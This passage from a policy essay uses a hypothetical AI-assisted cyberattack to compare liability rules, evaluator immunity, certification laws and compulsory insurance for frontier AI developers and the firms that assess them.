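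Recovery of the $800 million in lost business is also doubtful. In 2019 the California Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover lost income when the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. The freight companies are in a better position because the attack ruined their equipment, but a shop that merely waited for its deliveries would probably get nothing.

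Product liability might offer another route. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective design if a safer one was practical, but it isn't settled whether an AI model is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, after her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. A new European Union law treats software as a product if it goes on sale after 9 December 2026. But only individuals can claim under that law, so it would not help a freight company.

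Despite these gaps, liability has an advantage over detailed regulation. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025), in which the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) comments on a state report, argues that liability grows automatically with the risk and leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which often knows best which ones are worth the money. LawAI would let developers and their customers divide liability by contract, except for harm to outsiders such as the freight companies, which had no contract with Larch and no chance to bargain.

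### The same attack under different rules

The table shows how much Birch's favourable assessment would help Larch, and whether the freight companies could also sue Birch.

| | What passing does for Larch | Can the freight companies sue Birch? |
|---|---|---|
| Company standard with optional testing | Serves as ordinary evidence of care | Perhaps, if a court finds that Birch owed them a duty |
| California's SB 813 as first drafted | Defeats the property claims unless Larch acted intentionally | Probably not, since the defence was not limited to developers |
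| California's SB 813 as enacted | Serves as relevant evidence that does not settle the case | Perhaps; the act gives evaluators no immunity |
| Connecticut's pilot | Serves as evidence if the state approved Birch to verify this kind of risk | Perhaps; the act gives evaluators no immunity |
| FRONTIER Act | Serves as ordinary evidence of care | No, because the attack injured nobody |

The March 2025 text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025) made certification by a state-designated private body a complete defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except where the defendant's misconduct was intentional. Larch didn't intend the attack, so the freight companies would have lost their property claims even with Birch's warning. According to the bill's findings, lower litigation risk would encourage investment and promote "heightened care" by companies seeking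 certification.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee said a bill protecting certified AI developers from liability would give them "near total immunity", and thought it would make companies less careful. The committee reasoned that a developer would have little financial reason to look for new dangers after certification, and that a business using the model might avoid looking for faults so that nobody could accuse it of intentional harm. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that a company could already show a court that it had met good standards, so it needed a special defence only if the standards were poor. The committee also noted that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies and thought only a handful of organisations would qualify.

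Legislators then weakened SB 813's liability shield in stages. By May 2025, certification created only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which victims could rebut (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). Later drafts dropped the presumption, according to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed the act reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). It provides that an audit done to a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A court would probably have decided much the same without the act. The act does not require anyone to hire an evaluator. It takes effect on 1 January, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, but the state agency has until 2028 to write the criteria for designating evaluators.

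The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) makes a certificate more than ordinary evidence but less than a complete defence. A developer can show the jury its certificate in a private lawsuit over injury or property damage, but only for a risk that the state has approved the evaluator to verify. If the state had approved Birch for biological risks alone, Larch could not use the certificate in a case about hacking. The developer also loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, materially misled the evaluator or failed to make a repair that the evaluator required. Larch could probably still use its certificate, because Birch suggested identity checks but did not require them.

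Connecticut's attorney general and agencies can bring enforcement cases without the court hearing about the certificate, so it offers no protection against the state. The pilot runs from October 2027 to March 2031. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026) explains that the consumer protection department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it opens. Few lawsuits over a certified model could reach a jury by then, so legislators will probably have to decide whether to extend the approach before knowing how juries treat a certificate.

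The FRONTIER Act gives Larch no protection, because the general state laws that the U.S. House of Representatives text does not pre-empt should include negligence. The act would also improve the evidence by requiring Larch and Birch to keep the full assessment report and its supporting materials for at least five years. Larch's written reply to any recommended repair would be evidence too. The freight companies couldn't get these documents through a freedom of information request, but a court could order Larch to hand them over.

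### Immunity for licensed evaluators

The bill makes a licensed evaluator immune from all claims under federal or state law for losses that occur if a catastrophic risk from a model it assessed materializes. The evaluator needs only to have held a licence at the time of the assessment, so it keeps its immunity even if it did the work poorly or later lost its licence.

The only exception covers death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The freight companies lost property, so they could not sue Birch even if it had deliberately hidden what it knew.

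Suppose instead that the attack had shut down hospitals and killed 60 people. Their families could sue Birch in federal court, but they would have to prove wilful misconduct, which is hard. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a 2005 law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medicines. Laziness or recklessness would not be enough. The families would have to show that Birch acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded an obvious risk so great that harm would very probably outweigh any benefit.

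The families would need "clear and convincing" evidence, which means their account must be highly probable. In most civil cases it only has to be more likely than not. They also couldn't demand Birch's internal documents until the court had considered a request to dismiss the lawsuit, so they would have to build much of their case from a redacted report. An evaluator that had followed the bill's rules and the Under Secretary's guidance could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

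The bill's immunity for evaluators has some odd gaps. If the attack had destroyed only $900 million of property, below the bill's $1 billion threshold, the companies could argue that no catastrophic risk had materialized, so Birch had no immunity. An evaluator might then face lawsuits over a serious accident but not over a worse one. The bill doesn't state whether a subcontractor, such as the biology laboratory, shares the immunity. Compliance auditors, who work under a different section, have no immunity.

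Supporters of immunity argue that nobody would do the work without it. Birch makes a profit of about $1 million a year from Larch. If an attack like this has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year, and the victims would have a 1 in 10 chance of winning $1.2 billion from Birch, the expected cost to Birch is $600,000 a year. If the chance of an attack were 1 in 120, the expected cost would equal the profit. Congress faced a similar problem with childhood vaccines in the 1980s, when lawsuits drove several manufacturers out of the market. In 1986 it limited the lawsuits but also set up a fund to compensate injured children. The FRONTIER Act has no such fund, though victims could still sue the developer.

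That calculation overstates the danger to Birch. A company can't pay more than it has, and its owners normally lose only what they invested. If Birch had $10 million, a $1.2 billion judgment would take that $10 million and put the company out of business. That would still worry its owners, but they might accept the risk for a higher fee.

Financial auditors work without blanket immunity. American courts have long limited negligence claims by strangers who relied on an audit. In 1931 Benjamin Cardozo, then a judge in New York, warned of "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class." But clients can sue a careless auditor. Investors who buy newly issued shares on the basis of audited accounts can also sue if the accounts contain serious errors, unless the auditor proves that it investigated reasonably. In 2018 a federal judge ordered PwC to pay $625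 million for failing to detect a fraud at Colonial Bank, and PwC settled for $335 million the next year. Large firms still compete for audits, although a firm like PwC can survive a loss that would bankrupt a young AI evaluator.

The objection to immunity is that it removes the main private reason for care. Birch could still lose its licence, and knowingly lying to a federal agency would still be a crime, but both threats depend on officials noticing. If the freight companies could sue, they would have $1.2 billion at stake and therefore a strong reason to find out how many rewordings Birch had tried.

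A cap would protect evaluators while keeping some of that pressure. Germany caps an auditor's liability at €16 million for ordinary negligence in auditing a listed company, with no cap for gross negligence. Congress could set a cap at, for example, five times the evaluator's yearly fee and lift it for recklessness. Congress should also extend the exception to property damage, because a cyberattack can do enormous damage without injuring anyone.

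### Compulsory insurance instead

LawAI proposes compulsory liability insurance as an alternative in the AI Frontiers essay on who hires evaluators. An insurer would examine Larch before offering a policy, charge more if it found weak safeguards, and pay the victims if Larch was liable for a disaster. Larch would still choose and pay the insurer, but an insurer that approved weak safeguards to win Larch's business would risk its own capital.

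LawAI argues that insurers can make customers more careful when the customers had too little reason for care to begin with. This is its reply to the frequent objection that insurance makes customers careless because someone else will pay. In LawAI's example, a homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but isn't rewarded for protecting them. An insurer that covers most of the street saves money whenever a fire doesn't spread, so it has a better reason to pay for prevention. An insurer that covered several AI developers might likewise pay for research into safeguards that all of them could use.

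Insurers have evaluated dangerous technology before. Hartford Steam Boiler began insuring boilers in 1866, when explosions were common, and sent engineers to inspect them. But insurers can misjudge risk even when their own capital is at stake. Before 2008 the insurer AIG sold protection against losses on mortgage securities, and it later needed a government rescue of up to $182 billion.

An insurer also cares only about losses it may have to pay for. If a court would reject the freight companies' claim for lost business, the insurer has no reason to prevent that loss. It has no particular reason to publish its findings either, so the public might learn only that Larch was insured.

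### Policy limits

A policy limit reduces the insurer's incentive to require precautions as well as the compensation available to victims. The identity checks would cut the yearly chance of the attack from 0.5% to 0.1%. If Larch's policy covered the full $1.2 billion, the checks would save the insurer an expected $4.8 million a year. They cost $3 million, so the insurer could afford to require them and offset their cost with a discount. With a limit of $300 million, the expected saving would be only $1.2 million. The limit would have to be at least $750 million for the checks to save the insurer as much as they cost.

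The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. A law could require more cover, if insurers were willing to sell it. But no policy would come near to covering the $10 trillion loss from the epidemic that Larch's evaluator considered. An insurer with a $1 billion limit would bear one ten-thousandth of that loss.

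Several proposals try to cover losses above the limit:

- *Reinsuring AI* (2025) suggests three layers: compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring losses that fall short of catastrophe, and federal reinsurance for extreme ones.
- Trout (2024) would replace the top layer with a compulsory government programme that charges each developer according to its risk. Dealing directly with developers, without insurers in between, would let the government reward specific precautions.
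- The University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2025) published a proposal to make developers share liability for harm beyond one company's means. They might then insure one another, as many large American law firms do, and would have a reason to watch each other's safety.
- AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a separate fund and collect regular payments from the developer, but can lose the money if a defined disaster happens. Regulators could make a minimum amount compulsory.

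Nuclear power is already insured in layers. Each American reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all the reactor owners contribute to a pool, bringing total coverage to about $16 billion. The pool's cost is spread across more than 90 reactors, whereas five AI developers splitting a $16 billion loss equally would owe $3.2 billion each.

None of these arrangements can deal with human extinction, since nobody would be left to compensate. Trout acknowledges that governments couldn't pay for existential harm either, so they have no financial reason to price the risk properly. A government would need some other reason to charge for such risks or forbid them.

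### Insurance in 2026

Insurers have mostly been pulling back from covering AI. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to limit what they pay for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. The insurer Mosaic called the technology too much of a "black box". Insurers may be worried by cases like that of Wolf River Electric, a solar installer suing Google for $110 million. It says false statements in Google's search results cost it $24 million in sales in 2024. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, has offered American insurers ready-made clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

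These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, but insurers of developers have even less data for pricing risk. They can price car accidents from millions of claims, but there is no record of AI-assisted epidemics. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies missing information as the most basic problem. Insurers can't see which models their customers run, how they govern them, or whether the safeguards they describe exist. Insurance against hacking took about 20 years to mature, and CSIS argues that even then insurers had learned to price the risk but not to check customers' defences well enough to reduce it.

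If Congress made insurance compulsory now, insurers might refuse to sell it, which would amount to a ban on new frontier models. Or they might add so many exclusions that Larch would meet the requirement with a policy that paid nothing after a cyberattack. A workable law would need to set minimum coverage, restrict exclusions, and provide a public insurer of last resort.

Insurers would also need someone to inspect the models. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that licensed evaluators would make an insurance market possible by giving insurers findings they could trust. Freedman runs Fathom, so he has an interest in the answer, but the claim fits CSIS's findings. An insurer could also choose and pay the evaluator. If Larch's insurer had hired Ash and had $1.2 billion at stake, it would have wanted to see all hundred rewordings.

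Fathom wants compulsory verification for catastrophic risks and a voluntary system for ordinary injuries and property damage, with better access to insurance as one reward for taking part. Policy limits support much of that division, because an insurer has good reason to prevent a loss it would pay in full and little reason to prevent one ten thousand times larger than the policy. A billion-dollar cyberattack counts as catastrophic under the FRONTIER Act but is small enough to insure, so Larch could reasonably face both requirements.
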